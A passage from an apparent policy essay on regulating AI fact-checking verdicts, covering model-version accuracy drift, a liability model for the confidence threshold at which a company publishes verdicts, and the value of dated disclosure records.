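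The result may also no longer hold when the model changes. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test by the company Vectara of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models from four large companies ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Summarising a document isn't the same as fact-checking, but regulators shouldn't assume that a new version is at least as accurate as the one they tested.

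Liability has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance what a good record or a fair test looks like. A company that has to pay for the harm caused by its wrong verdicts has a reason to improve its searches, correct errors quickly and abstain when it is unsure. The same reason applies in private chats, where no outsider sees the mistake.

The incentive works well only if the payments are about right. Suppose a wrong verdict does harm *h*, and a right one is worth *b* to the user but earns the company only *r*. A company that pays for all the harm will publish a verdict when its probability of being right exceeds

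h / (r + h).

If *h* is ten times *b*, the best threshold for users is 91%, as before. But if the company earns only a fifth of the benefit, it will publish only when it is at least 98% sure, and users will lose many answers that would have helped them. If it also has to pay for only one harm in twenty, the threshold drops to about 71%, and it will publish far too many doubtful verdicts. Publishing too much seems the more likely problem for everyday claims, because each person's loss is usually small and hard to trace to one answer.

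Disclosure would make some of those losses easier to trace. Someone who missed a deadline would have a dated record of the verdict, the passages behind it and the model version, and could show whether the company's system had retrieved a page with the correct date but failed to use it. Benchmark testers could sample real verdicts from the same records instead of relying on questions they wrote themselves. A record can also help a person decide whether to believe a verdict on a claim that nobody has checked before, which an average score or a payment after the harm can't do.
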